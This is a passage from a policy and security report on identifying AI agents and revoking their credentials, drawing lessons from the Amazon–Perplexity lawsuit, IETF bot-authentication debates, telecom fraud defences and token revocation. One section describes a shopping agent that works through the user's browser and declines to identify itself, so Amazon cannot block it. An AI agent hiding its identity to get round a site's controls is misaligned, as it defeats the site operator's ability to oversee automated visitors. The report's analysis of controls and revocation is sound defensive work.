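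So signing protects the travel company's name better than it protects the hotel. If the hotel knows that the travel company always signs, it can reject any unsigned request in that company's name, and impostors gain nothing by copying the label. But the hotel can't make impostors identify themselves if they use no name at all. Payments have a similar gap. A shop may demand a mandate from anything that identifies itself as an agent, but an agent with a card number can fill in the ordinary checkout form as a person would.

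An agent operator therefore has a reason to sign only if websites treat signed agents at least as well as unsigned ones.

### Amazon and the agents that won't say who they are

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes the web browser Comet, which has an assistant that can shop for its user. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that it wouldn't allow the company's AI products in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a user-agent label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

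Amazon had trouble recognising Comet's assistant because it works through the customer's own browser and login. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the page on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on what to do next. Only the browser contacts Amazon, so the assistant's activity appears to come from the customer.

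Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold and then overturned it on August 4. It held that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously ruled on AI agents under this law. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down another request from Amazon on September 10.

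The decision doesn't establish a right to shop anonymously. Cooley points out that it concerned a temporary order, applied only to the hacking law and a similar California one, and left open claims that Perplexity broke a contract. The result might also be different for an agent that contacts Amazon directly from its maker's servers, as most cloud agents do, including the travel company's.

Amazon now cites its contracts with customers to justify blocking AI agents. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 20 Amazon started blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, with a message saying that unauthorised agents violate the conditions customers agree to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, but Amazon had evidently found another way to recognise it. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of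 telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should be open about what they are and let restaurants decide whether to take part. It says that Muse appears to store customers' login details. Meta says that it securely stores whatever users share, and that the agent can use this information without seeing it. In the Perplexity case, Amazon also argued that agents make shopping worse and force it to filter out false ad views before billing advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. These are reasonable concerns for a shop to have, but the appeals court found the evidence of harm weak.

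Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to use criminal law to block a rival product that its own customers had chosen, as PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026) reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, warned more broadly in a joint brief with Mozilla and others that Amazon's reading of the law would give companies a veto over how people view public web pages. Amazon also has its own shopping assistant, so it has a commercial interest in which agents it admits.

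I think Amazon is making two separate demands, that an agent identify itself and that it leave when the store objects. Perplexity had an obvious reason to refuse the first, because identifying its agent would have made the second easy to enforce. A law could require agents to identify themselves and also limit a dominant store's right to turn them away, so that agents would lose less by being honest. The courts in this case haven't considered such a rule.

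### Objections from the engineers

Some engineers who write internet standards doubt that websites should learn who is visiting at all. At a Web Bot Auth meeting in Montreal in November 2025, participants disagreed so much that the chairs dropped the detailed proposals and went back to discussing what the problem was (IETF, 2025).

Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, that checks what prices a shop shows to an anonymous customer. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. Eric Rescorla said that anonymous browsing is worth protecting, and that the group should concentrate on bots that send too much traffic. Alissa Cooper questioned whether identity was a good guide to behaviour, and worried about well-meaning developers without much money. Mark Nottingham, who explained the group's original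 motivation, conceded that reputations build up over time, which might leave a few large companies in control. Gillmor feared that the main result would be a fast lane for well-resourced companies.

Automated traffic is a real problem for websites. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that more than half of internet traffic now comes from machines, and that AI training accounts for 52 percent of requests from the crawlers it classifies, up from 22 percent in spring 2025. Cloudflare sells bot protection, but it also handles enough of the web's traffic to be well placed to count bots. A site that pays for every page it serves can't ignore these requests, whatever its views on anonymity.

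Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a compromise in which a website could tell wanted traffic from unwanted, and limit how much it accepts, without connecting any request to a particular sender. Systems of this kind use *anonymous credentials*, which work a little like a book of unnumbered tickets. An issuer the website trusts gives an agent tickets for a certain number of visits. The website can check that each ticket is genuine and unused, but neither the website nor the issuer can tell which agent the ticket went to.

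The working group scheduled 40 minutes each for the signed and anonymous designs at its July 2026 meeting (IETF, 2026). It has since adopted the signed design as its own document. Rescorla and Barnes's proposal was still an individual draft in July.

Someone still has to issue anonymous tickets, and that issuer controls who gets them. Apple already issues tickets to devices that prove they are genuine Apple hardware. *Keeping the Web Open and Private in the Bot Era*, an essay from June 2026, objects that such systems put a few hardware companies in charge of who can use the web, and argues that any website should be able to vouch for visitors. Other websites would decide whose tickets to accept, and would refuse those from careless issuers.

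Anonymous tickets would also leave the hotel with nobody to contact if agents reserved all its rooms and never paid. It could still stop accepting tickets from the issuer.

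## How quickly can a compromised identity be cut off?

A hotel that refuses every ticket from a careless issuer also turns away honest agents. Phone companies similarly harmed their own customers when they shut off cloned phones. FindLaw's *Cellular Fraud* explains that an operator that noticed unusual calls contacted the customer to confirm the fraud, then cancelled the pair of numbers that both phones were sending. This disabled the clone and also the customer's phone, until the operator reprogrammed the customer's phone with a new phone number. If nobody noticed the unusual calls, the clone could keep running until the customer disputed the bill.

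The customer lost her phone number because it was also part of her credential. Once phones had secret keys, a phone operator could replace a customer's key without changing her number. An agent operator can do the same if it gives each agent a lasting name and a separate key.

### Blocking a stolen handset

When someone reports a stolen phone, the operator can disable the SIM, but the thief can put another SIM in the handset and sell it. Operators therefore also block the handset's serial number, the IMEI. The GSMA's *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026) sets out how they share these blocks:

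1. The owner reports the theft to her operator, which finds the handset's serial number.
2. The operator sends the number to the GSMA's registry, along with a reason for the block.
3. The registry adds the number to a worldwide list and prepares a file of recent changes for each operator that blocks phones.
4. Those operators download their files and update their own lists.
5. When a handset tries to connect, the network compares its serial number with the list and can refuse it, whatever SIM it contains.

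The GSMA has merged operators' lists every day since 1996, according to its *IMEI Database Overview* (2014), so a report can reach other participating networks in a day or two. Coverage is a bigger problem than speed. CTIA counts more than 170 contributors in over 45 countries, including insurers and other companies that don't run networks. Some operators report stolen phones but cannot block them. A Metropolitan Police official told British MPs in 2025 that the blocking agreement covered only about a tenth of the world's phone networks.

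Thieves respond by shipping phones to countries that don't take part, according to Mobile News' *Fighting Back*. British networks block stolen handsets, yet phone thefts in London rose from 64,000 in 2023 to 80,000 in 2024, according to AppleInsider's *Apple accused of cashing in as UK battles phone theft surge*. Police allege that one smuggling network sent up to 40,000 stolen phones from the UK to China in a year (Tahir, 2025, *Phone giants under pressure to 'design out' thefts*).

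London's figures don't show that the blocks are useless, because theft might have risen even faster without them. The evidence that they work is also thin. A workshop abstract from the UN's telecoms agency, ITU (2018), reports that theft fell nationally in some countries that introduced regulation, but the available passage gives no figures and goes on to promote a blockchain system for sharing the lists.

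A thief can also rewrite the serial number. If he invents one, a list of stolen phones won't contain it. Cullen International's *Latin American countries promote user registration and measures against handset theft* (2021) reports that Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru had dealt with this by allowing only handsets with registered serial numbers. But a thief can also copy the number of an honest person's registered phone. Blocking that number would disable both handsets, much as cancelling a cloned identity did in the 1990s. The GSMA's registry can flag a number as a known or suspected duplicate, which at least gives operators a reason to investigate before they block it.

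Professional Security's *MPs ask for answers to mobile phone theft* describes a letter in which British MPs ask the government why Apple, Google and Samsung haven't stopped stolen phones from connecting to cloud accounts abroad. Google replied that it had invested in other theft protections, according to the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*. A cloud block would work even in countries whose phone networks ignore the shared list. It would also make a mistaken or malicious report more damaging, because the owner couldn't escape the block by changing networks.

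### Disconnecting a phone company

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can cut off an entire phone company. Companies that carry calls must describe their defences against illegal robocalls in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, and other companies may accept calls directly from them only if their filings appear there. When the FCC removes a company's filing, its direct partners must block its calls, except those to emergency services.

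The largest removal began with a missed deadline. The table draws on *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2026), an FCC order to some of the companies involved, and on FCC announcements (2025, 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 26, 2024 | Deadline for companies to update their filings |
| March 29, 2024 | The FCC warns companies that missed the deadline and gives them another month |
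| December 10, 2024 | The FCC orders 2,411 companies to correct their filings or explain themselves |
| August 6, 2025 | The FCC removes 185 companies |
| August 25, 2025 | The FCC removes another 1,203 |
| March 24, 2026 | The FCC gives 35 companies that it had provisionally reinstated 14 days to correct their filings |
| September 2, 2026 | The FCC removes 14 of those 35 |

The first mass removal came almost 18 months after the deadline. Many companies then asked to return, and the FCC let some back provisionally to limit disruption to consumers. The 14 companies it removed in September 2026 had gone through the whole process twice. After that decision, other phone companies had only two days to start blocking them.

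Almost all of the delay therefore came before the final order. Some of it was reasonable, because most of these companies had incomplete paperwork and the FCC hadn't established that each of them carried illegal calls. The evidence against the first 185 was stronger, because all of them had appeared in at least one traceback. The number of removals doesn't measure how many illegal calls the FCC prevented, and the FCC doesn't appear to have published an estimate.

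In July 2026, the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) proposed giving companies five days instead of ten to respond to serious accusations. The FCC also asked whether it should suspend companies during an investigation, or in extreme cases remove them without first letting them respond. The proposal would require a company facing removal to notify its customers, who may need time to find another provider.

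A removed company can also return under another name. The FCC linked One Owl Telecom to two companies it had already ordered to stop carrying illegal traffic, because all three shared staff, internet addresses and customers. It suspects that some people keep spare filings in the database to use after a removal. Software could look for such connections, but the FCC recognises that honest companies may also share offices or suppliers, or have similar names.

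### Four ways to cancel an agent's permission

Many access tokens carry the issuer's signature, so a service such as an airline's booking system can check them without contacting the issuer. This saves time, but the service will keep accepting a cancelled token until it learns of the cancellation or the token expires.

Expiry is the simplest protection because nobody has to send a warning. The issuer writes an end time into the token, and the airline rejects the token after that time. But tokens that expire sooner must be renewed more often, so an hour's outage at the issuer could stop every agent whose tokens last five minutes.

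The issuer can also publish a *revocation list*, a signed list of credentials it has cancelled before their expiry dates. The airline downloads the list and checks each credential against its copy. *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026), a paper on digital certificates, notes that a new list can take days to appear.

A *live status check* gives a fresher answer. For web certificates, the usual method has been the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which the relying party queries a server and is told whether the certificate is good, revoked or unknown. OAuth has a similar check for tokens. If the server doesn't answer, the relying party must choose between two policies, which Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* calls "hard fail" and "soft fail". Hard fail treats the credential as invalid, so a server outage locks out honest users. Soft fail accepts the credential,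 so a thief who can block the check can keep using a stolen one.

With *event signals*, the issuer sends out the news itself. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines how companies subscribe to one another's security messages, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines some of the messages. If the travel company discovered that someone had stolen its agent's credentials, the exchange could go like this:

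1. The airline has already subscribed to security messages about the travel company's agents.
2. The travel company sends a signed message that the agent's session is no longer valid.
3. The airline checks the signature and acknowledges the message. If no acknowledgement arrives, the travel company can send it again.
4. The airline decides what to do, which would normally mean ending the session and refusing the token.

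This can take seconds, but only between companies that have set it up in advance. A small hotel that never subscribed won't hear anything.

Booth and colleagues list SCIM as a possible way to revoke agents' identities across systems. SCIM can delete the agent's account at each service, but a token that the service issued earlier may still work if the service checks only the token's signature and expiry date.

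### What worked for websites

Several of these methods have been tested on the web on a huge scale. A website proves its identity with a certificate, and the visitor's browser is the relying party. If a thief copies the website's private key, browsers need to stop trusting the matching certificate.

Live checks worked poorly. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) reports that most browsers used soft fail, so they normally connected even if the server didn't answer. The checks also revealed to the certificate's issuer which websites people were visiting. In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Aas (2025) says this privacy risk was the main reason Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, closed its checking service in August 2025. At its busiest, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* (2025) concludes that this traffic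 wasn't making anyone more secure.

Let's Encrypt has moved towards shorter-lived certificates, and in January 2026 it made ones that last 160 hours, a little under a week, available to everyone. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation unreliable and explains that without shorter-lived certificates, a stolen key could remain useful for up to 90 days. The six-day certificates don't include an address for checking whether they have been revoked, according to *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*, from Let's Encrypt's parent organisation, ISRG.

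But most websites haven't made this change. *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, which Let's Encrypt updated in July 2026, states that the vast majority of its certificates still last 90 days. Let's Encrypt plans to reduce the maximum to 45 days by February 2028, before an industry limit of 47 days starts in March 2029. A website that can't renew its certificate automatically would struggle with a six-day limit.

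Improved revocation lists also challenge the idea that revocation can't work. The old lists add up to about 300 megabytes, too much for every browser to download each day. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes a compressed version that needs an average of 300 kilobytes of downloads a day and covers all the revoked certificates in public logs. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours and checks certificates against it locally. Chrome's list covers only about 1 percent of revocations. Mozilla found that Firefox's live checks had typically delayed a connection by 100 milliseconds, and that connections became faster as Firefox stopped using them.

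The same approach could work between companies' servers. In *Atlas* (2026), a prototype for connected devices, gateways subscribe to compressed lists of revoked devices and check them locally.

Experience on the web favours methods that let the relying party decide without checking with anyone else at the moment of connection. Live checks may still suit some agents better than they suited browsers. The travel company already knows which airlines its agents visit, so a status check wouldn't reveal much to it. The airline could use soft fail for searches and hard fail for refunds, so that an outage would delay only the risky actions. Card payments work roughly this way, since a shop normally asks the bank before approving a large purchase.

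### How much can a thief do before the cutoff?

Suppose a thief steals an agent's token just after the airline issues it. Let L be the token's life, D the time until somebody detects the theft, and P the time that the revocation then takes to reach the relying parties. If the thief can't renew the token, he can use it for

min(L, D + P)

which means whichever is shorter, the token's life or the time needed to detect and revoke it. If he can renew it, expiry doesn't stop him, and he has the full D + P.

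Suppose detection takes 20 minutes, revocation takes another 15, and the thief makes five requests a second. A stolen 60-minute token works for 35 minutes, long enough for 10,500 requests, while a 5-minute token allows 1,500. But if the thief can renew the token, he can make 10,500 requests in either case.

Short-lived tokens help somewhat even then, if the issuer can refuse renewals as soon as it learns of the theft. The thief's last 5-minute token expires within five minutes of that refusal, so P can't be more than five minutes.

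| Thief's position | 60-minute token | 5-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Can't renew | 10,500 requests | 1,500 |
| Can renew until the revocation reaches every relying party | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| Can renew until the issuer learns of the theft | 10,500 | Up to 7,500 |

By the same calculation, the web's timetable would be too slow for many agents. At five requests a second, a thief could make 216,000 requests in the 12 hours between Firefox's updates and about 2.9 million during the life of a six-day certificate.

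The speed of detection can easily matter more than everything else. In the Salesloft Drift theft, 12 days passed between the first known use of the stolen tokens and their revocation, so faster messages between companies would have made little difference. Even very short-lived tokens offer limited protection, because the intruder needed just over three minutes to copy the text of Cloudflare's support cases. An airline can reduce that kind of damage by limiting how much any one token can do per minute.

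### Stopping one agent without stopping the rest

When an agent delegates part of its job, the second agent may receive its own token, which may still work after the first agent's token is cancelled. If each token records the whole delegation chain, the airline can refuse every token derived from the cancelled one. Otherwise each company has to warn the next. If three companies are warned in turn and each warning takes 15 minutes, the last company hears 45 minutes after detection. Including the 20 minutes for detection, a thief at the end of the chain has 65 minutes, enough for 19,500 requests.

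Cutting off an agent may also interrupt a task. If the travel company stops it after it has paid for the woman's flight but before it has booked her hotel, she has a ticket to Lisbon but no room. An agent moving a company's records might have deleted the originals before it finished checking the copies. Letting a compromised agent finish would be reckless, so someone else needs to take over, using a new credential and a log of what the agent has done. If the agent is faulty rather than compromised, the airline could let it cancel reservations but not make new ones. The FCC makes a similar exception when it lets a removed phone company's customers keep calling emergency services.

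Cancelling an identity can be much more disruptive if many running instances share it. Suppose 2,000 customers have agents working under the name "booking agent", and a thief steals one agent's token. If an airline blocks the name to protect that customer, it also interrupts service for the other 1,999. Websites can have the same problem. *Managed TLS Under Migration* notes that when several share a certificate, revoking it for one may affect them all. The instance identifiers that Alan Chan and colleagues proposed would avoid this problem for agents if each identifier came with its own key.

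Many companies aren't ready to be that precise. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security executives, 21 percent said their organisations managed agents' access through shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions. Another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), found that 68 percent of organisations couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. A company in that position might have to lock an employee's account to stop her agent.

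Fast revocation also creates a new way to attack someone. A competitor could falsely report that the travel company's key had leaked, and an airline that acted on every report would block all of the company's bookings. The handset registry reduces this risk by accepting reports only from approved organisations and recording which one made each report. Only the organisation that flagged a handset can remove the flag, according to the GSMA. That stops a thief from clearing a stolen phone, but an owner whose phone was flagged by mistake depends on the same organisation to correct it.

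For leaked keys, Let's Encrypt accepts revocation requests signed with the certificate's own private key, which a competitor without the key can't make. If a stranger does make one, the key has leaked, and Let's Encrypt should revoke the certificate whatever the stranger's motives.

Checking a signature can't settle a complaint that an agent has behaved badly, because the agent may have signed with its own key. The airline could respond with a short suspension that ends automatically unless someone produces evidence. It could also limit the suspension to the action in the complaint, and give less weight to reports from anyone who has made false ones. The FCC is also considering time limits on suspensions of phone companies, but it hasn't decided whether a suspended company's partners would have to block all its calls.

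### How fast can companies stop an agent today?

Most of the public evidence comes from surveys. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, surveyed more than 3,400 people for its *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026). Of those asked, 56 percent didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32 percent believed they could do it within an hour, and 7 percent thought it would take longer. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12 percent of respondents said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems.

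Okta's respondents were more confident. About 26 percent said they could revoke an agent's access within minutes and 55 percent within hours, while 5 percent said they couldn't identify or stop a rogue agent at all. Half of the companies that rated their own controls as advanced said they could revoke access within minutes. Okta sells identity management software, so it benefits if readers conclude that better controls lead to faster responses.

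The two surveys don't necessarily conflict. Okta asked senior security executives, while ISACA's respondents included auditors and privacy staff who may not know what their colleagues can do. The questions also differed. Cancelling an agent's access to a database may take one command. Halting the whole system means finding every running instance and every token it has passed on. A company that takes four hours would allow 72,000 requests at the rate in the example above.

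These are people's estimates of their own organisations, and nobody appears to have published timings from drills. A company could measure P fairly easily by cancelling a test agent's token and having another program try it at each service until every service rejects it. D would be harder to measure because staff would have to stage a misuse of the token without warning the people who monitor the agents.

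## What did the telecom countermeasures cost, and who paid?

Phone companies and regulators have published far more about fraud losses than about the cost of reducing them. In the table, "no public figure" means nobody appears to have published a total.

| Measure | Fraud addressed | Evidence that it worked | Money cost | Burden on users | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge-response | Cloning | Strong, though other defences helped | No public figure | Needed a compatible phone | Operators and buyers of new phones |
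| Radio fingerprinting | Cloning of older phones | Good, but mostly from the industry | No public figure | Almost none | Operators |
| US SIM-swap rules | SIM swaps and port-out fraud | None yet for the rules themselves | About $16,000 per company (partial official estimate) to $500,000 or more (industry) | Extra checks and notices | Phone companies |
| Signalling firewalls | False signalling messages | Encouraging, from a biased sample | No public figure | Almost none | Operators |
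| UK ban on leasing Global Titles | Tracking and interception | Not yet measured | Ofcom withheld the figures | Little expected | Operators that leased out addresses, and their customers |
| STIR/SHAKEN | Spoofed caller ID | Mixed | $39 million to $780 million a year, plus setup | Some honest calls get a low rating | Each phone company |
| SIM registration | Anonymous misuse of SIMs | Weak | No public figure | Heavy, especially for people without identity documents | Operators, governments and customers |

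Phone companies can pass some of these costs on through higher bills, so the last column shows who paid first.

### The price of stopping clones

People in the industry disagreed about whether challenge-response, which they called authentication, was expensive. RCR Wireless reported that participants at a 1997 fraud conference considered it the easiest and cheapest method available. A year later, AirTouch's fraud manager told Gregson that it was "difficult and expensive to install". The manager was explaining why new digital operators with no cloning problem hadn't bought it, so both descriptions may be right.

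AT&T's wireless company had installed authentication in 105 of its cellular markets by 1997 and fingerprinting in only four. That is consistent with authentication being cheaper, although AT&T may also have needed fingerprinting only where cloning was worst.

Fingerprinting was easier on customers than PINs because it required no extra dialing, according to Urgent Communications' *Fight cellular cloning with a fraud control system*. The article credits one fingerprinting product with cutting fraud by as much as 85 percent, but it relies heavily on the manufacturer and an operator that had bought the product. It doesn't give the product's price.

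CTIA's figures imply that annual fraud losses fell by about $650 million between 1996 and 1998. A saving that large could have justified heavy spending on equipment, but we can't work out the return without knowing what operators spent. The AirTouch manager doubted that losses would fall far below 1 percent of revenue, because managers would put less money and effort into fighting fraud once losses were that low. Easing off at that point is commercially reasonable if another dollar spent on defence would save less than a dollar of fraud.

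### A $10,000 answer to a $2,000 problem

For some small carriers, anti-fraud equipment could cost more than the fraud it was meant to stop. In 1999, CTIA's head of fraud prevention, Tom McClure, asked Gregson why a carrier would install $10,000 of equipment "to fix a $2,000 problem". But criminals could use numbers stolen from a large carrier's customers in the small carrier's territory.

Suppose these clones cost other carriers $15,000, and the equipment would stop all of the fraud.

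| | Small carrier | Other carriers | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud prevented | $2,000 | $15,000 | $17,000 |
| Cost of equipment | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Gain or loss | −$8,000 | +$15,000 | +$7,000 |

If the small carrier buys the equipment, it loses $8,000 and the other carriers gain $15,000, so the industry as a whole gains $7,000. The other carriers could make the purchase worthwhile for the small carrier by paying it $9,000, which would leave it $1,000 ahead and them $6,000 ahead. But each of them would prefer that somebody else paid.

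The $15,000 must exclude roaming fees that one carrier pays another, since those don't make the industry as a whole poorer. But they further weaken the small carrier's incentive, because it may collect fees for calls made on clones of other companies' phones.

McClure's comparison also depends on the period it covers. If the carrier loses $2,000 every year, equipment that lasts more than five years pays for itself, ignoring interest and maintenance.

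Carriers sometimes used pressure rather than money to get other carriers to install authentication. According to RCR Wireless, the small Georgia operator felt pressure from carriers in larger markets. It installed authentication because of the losses it expected, then made sure that its roaming partners and neighbours did the same.

### Two very different bills for SIM-swap rules

The lowest estimate for the American SIM-swap rules comes from the FCC's *Supporting Statement* (2024), which the agency prepared for the White House's paperwork review. The estimate covers only port-outs, which are transfers of numbers to other companies. For an average provider, the FCC estimated $7,873 to set up notices of transfer requests, $350 to tell customers what protections they could use and $7,916 to set up a way to report fraud. The total is about $16,000 per provider, or $9.7 million for 600 providers.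 That is less than 3 cents for each of 365 million mobile customers.

Trade groups gave much higher figures. The Competitive Carriers Association, which represents smaller carriers, submitted estimates that add up to between $450,000 and $570,000 per carrier. NCTA, the cable industry's association, said providers expected to spend $500,000 to $1 million. CTIA put the cost of outside contractors at tens of thousands of dollars for a regional company to millions for a national one.

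Much of the difference comes from what each side counted. The FCC left out the cost of building account locks and investigating fraud, because the paperwork law doesn't cover them, and it estimated the cost of the SIM-change rules separately. The smaller carriers' figures include account locks and don't separate SIM changes from port-outs. The FCC raised its estimates in response to the complaints, but neither side has published a full estimate of compliance costs.

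The industry's cost figures would make the rules hard to justify on reported losses alone. If all 600 providers spent $500,000 each, the total would be $300 million, about 17 times the SIM-swap losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. But many victims never report their losses, and the new systems should last for years. The rules would look well worth their cost under the FCC's much lower estimate, but that estimate leaves out some of the most useful protections.

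When the FCC adopted the rules in 2023, it concluded that the notices and record-keeping would not significantly burden small businesses. Customers mainly face inconvenience. The FCC says more than 99 percent of port-out requests are legitimate, so nearly everyone who goes through an extra check is honest.

### What a signed call costs

The FCC's caller ID order, published in the Federal Register (2020), has the most detailed public cost estimate for any of the seven measures. Speakers at an FCC meeting had estimated that running STIR/SHAKEN would cost a phone company between $15,000 and $300,000 a year. The FCC multiplied both figures by about 2,600 companies to get a range of $39 million to $780 million a year. The largest companies also faced setup costs in the tens of millions of dollars.

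The FCC expected large benefits from ending illegal robocalls. It valued the nuisance of 30 billion scam calls a year at 10 cents each, or $3 billion, and cited a survey-based estimate of $10.5 billion in annual fraud losses. The survey, by the caller ID app maker Truecaller, found that 17 percent of adults had lost money to a phone scam in the past year, with an average loss of $244.

Together these benefits come to $13.5 billion, a total the FCC still used in 2025. Signing would have to prevent about 6 percent of that harm to cover the highest estimate of running costs, and only 0.3 percent to cover the lowest. According to the order, signing can't end illegal calls alone, so $13.5 billion is an upper limit on its benefits. I think signing was probably worth the money for the country as a whole, but the estimate of harm is too rough to say with much confidence how far the benefits exceeded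 the costs.

It looks much worse for a very small company. One rural provider with 319 customers expected to pay $100,000 a year:

$100,000 ÷ 319 ÷ 12 ≈ $26 per line per month

Another rural company, Smithville Telephone, calculated that the $3 billion benefit of avoiding nuisance calls was worth only 55 cents per line per month. Adding the fraud losses raises that to about $2.50, still a tenth of the small provider's cost. The FCC required each company to bear its own costs, which it expected to be proportional to the size and quality of the company's network. The small provider's figures suggest they were not, and the FCC proposed giving small companies more time.

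Companies may also face less obvious costs. Since September 2025, providers that must sign calls have needed their own token from the system's administrator. *FCC's Looming STIR/SHAKEN Requirements May Raise USF Obligations and Exposure* explains that applicants must have filed an annual revenue form with the FCC. The government also uses that form to calculate what a company owes the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service. A company filing for the first time could therefore face questions about past contributions.

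### Britain chooses the cheaper option

British regulators decided against signed caller IDs for the time being. NICC, which sets technical standards for British phone networks, had warned of a "huge financial and resource cost" and suggested that those who benefited could contribute. Ofcom's *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (2024) describes signing as "complex, costly and time-consuming". Ofcom also doubted that it would stop enough scam calls from abroad.

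In 2026, Ofcom settled on a simpler measure for calls from abroad that show a British mobile number. *Tackling scam calls from abroad* requires the first British network that receives such a call to hide the number unless the call arrives by a route that lets the network verify it. Ofcom expects the cost to be low, and several phone companies agreed, but Ofcom gives no figure.

The measure moves some of the burden to customers. A British traveller who phones home over an older foreign network may appear as "number withheld", and some people's phones reject such calls automatically. Ofcom had also proposed that operators route these calls through the traveller's home network, which could have restored the number. It dropped that proposal after BT and VodafoneThree objected to its difficulty and cost, and because newer networks are gradually reducing the need for it.

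Withholding a caller's number may have only a modest effect on whether people answer. In Ofcom's survey, 17 percent of phone users said they were likely to answer a call from a withheld number, compared with 24 percent for an unfamiliar British mobile number.

### Costs that Ofcom kept confidential

Only one operator gave Ofcom figures for the cost of migrating away from leased Global Titles, and Ofcom removed them from its published decision to ban leasing. Ofcom concluded that the ban would have a limited effect, partly because no British operator or lessee had complained of excessive costs. The lack of complaints is reasonable evidence, since those companies had every reason to complain, but it doesn't show how much they will spend. Some operators will also lose the rent they collect from leasing.

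Ofcom points out that the ban partly brings forward costs that companies would have faced anyway when 2G and 3G networks closed. One company that connects vehicles began moving them off leased addresses in 2018 and had moved about 94 percent by the end of 2024. Operators in Jersey and Guernsey, which the ban doesn't cover, warned of more serious losses.

Ofcom also describes firewalls, monitoring tools and security tests as normal defences, but does not say what they cost. An operator's firewall mainly protects its own customers, so the operator that pays for it gets most of the benefit.

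### Do phone companies act only when they lose money?

American operators paid for cloned calls themselves and made a large, successful effort to stop cloning. SIM-swap losses fall mainly on customers and banks, and leased Global Titles helped people track phones on other companies' networks. Regulators had to intervene on both SIM swaps and Global Title leasing. This suggests that phone companies work hardest on the fraud that costs them money.

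Counterpane (1997), a consultancy run by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, made a similar argument about American digital phones. It wrote that the industry had put more effort into preventing fraud because fraud "directly affects their bottom line". The phones' voice encryption relied on a type of cipher that the Union Army had broken during the American Civil War. The comparison is useful because the same industry designed both protections for the same phones. But Schneier was in a public dispute with the industry group CTIA at the time. US export controls also discouraged strong encryption, so money may not have been the only reason the encryption was weak.

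Some evidence fits the explanation less well. Operators had a strong incentive from the start to stop cloning, but old handsets and slow standard-setting delayed them for years. T-Mobile says it has nearly eliminated successful SIM swaps, even though its customers would have borne most of the direct losses.

Legal claims may have encouraged it. In 2025, lawyers for a T-Mobile customer announced that an arbitrator had ordered the company to pay about $33 million over a SIM swap that led to the theft of his cryptocurrency. That is almost twice the national SIM-swap losses reported to the FBI for 2025. But AT&T defeated most of a lawsuit by Michael Terpin, an investor who lost about $24 million in 2018, although an appeals court revived one of his claims in 2024. Either the carrier or the customer may therefore end up bearing the loss. EPIC asked the FCC to make carriers strictly liable when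 an employee helps with a breach, so that victims wouldn't have to prove negligence.

Fraud against other people can also cost an operator money indirectly. TalkTalk, a British phone company, told Ofcom that calls to its contact centres (presumably calls about scams) fell by about 60 percent after it started blocking certain spoofed calls from abroad. So operators have some reason to protect other people, but it is weaker and less predictable than the incentive to prevent direct losses of their own.

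Banks have borne much of the cost of scams that involve phones. In British cases closed in 2022 where criminals had tricked someone into making a payment, financial institutions refunded about 66 percent of the money. Ofcom cites an estimate that 18 percent of such scams began with a call or text, but those accounted for 44 percent of the £485 million lost.

### Who pays when someone abuses an agent's identity?

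Mobile operators in the 1990s absorbed the losses when thieves ran up charges on customers' accounts. With AI agents, who pays depends on what the thief takes and which contracts apply. If a thief steals an API key and runs up a bill, the customer is generally responsible under the standard terms of cloud and AI services, which cover even unauthorized activity on its account. The provider may cancel the charges, but often only as a matter of goodwill.

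An AI provider that collects the full bill can profit from theft, much as a small carrier could earn roaming fees from cloned phones. It still has reasons to prevent theft, including unpaid bills and angry customers. A spending limit enforced by the provider, unlike the one in OpenCode's Console, would be hard for a thief to avoid.

The company that stored the key may owe very little, because business software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to about a year's fees. If a customer pays $600 a year for key storage and a breach leads to $50,000 in AI charges, such a limit would leave the customer with $49,400 of the loss. The supplier therefore has much less reason to pay for better security than its customers would like.

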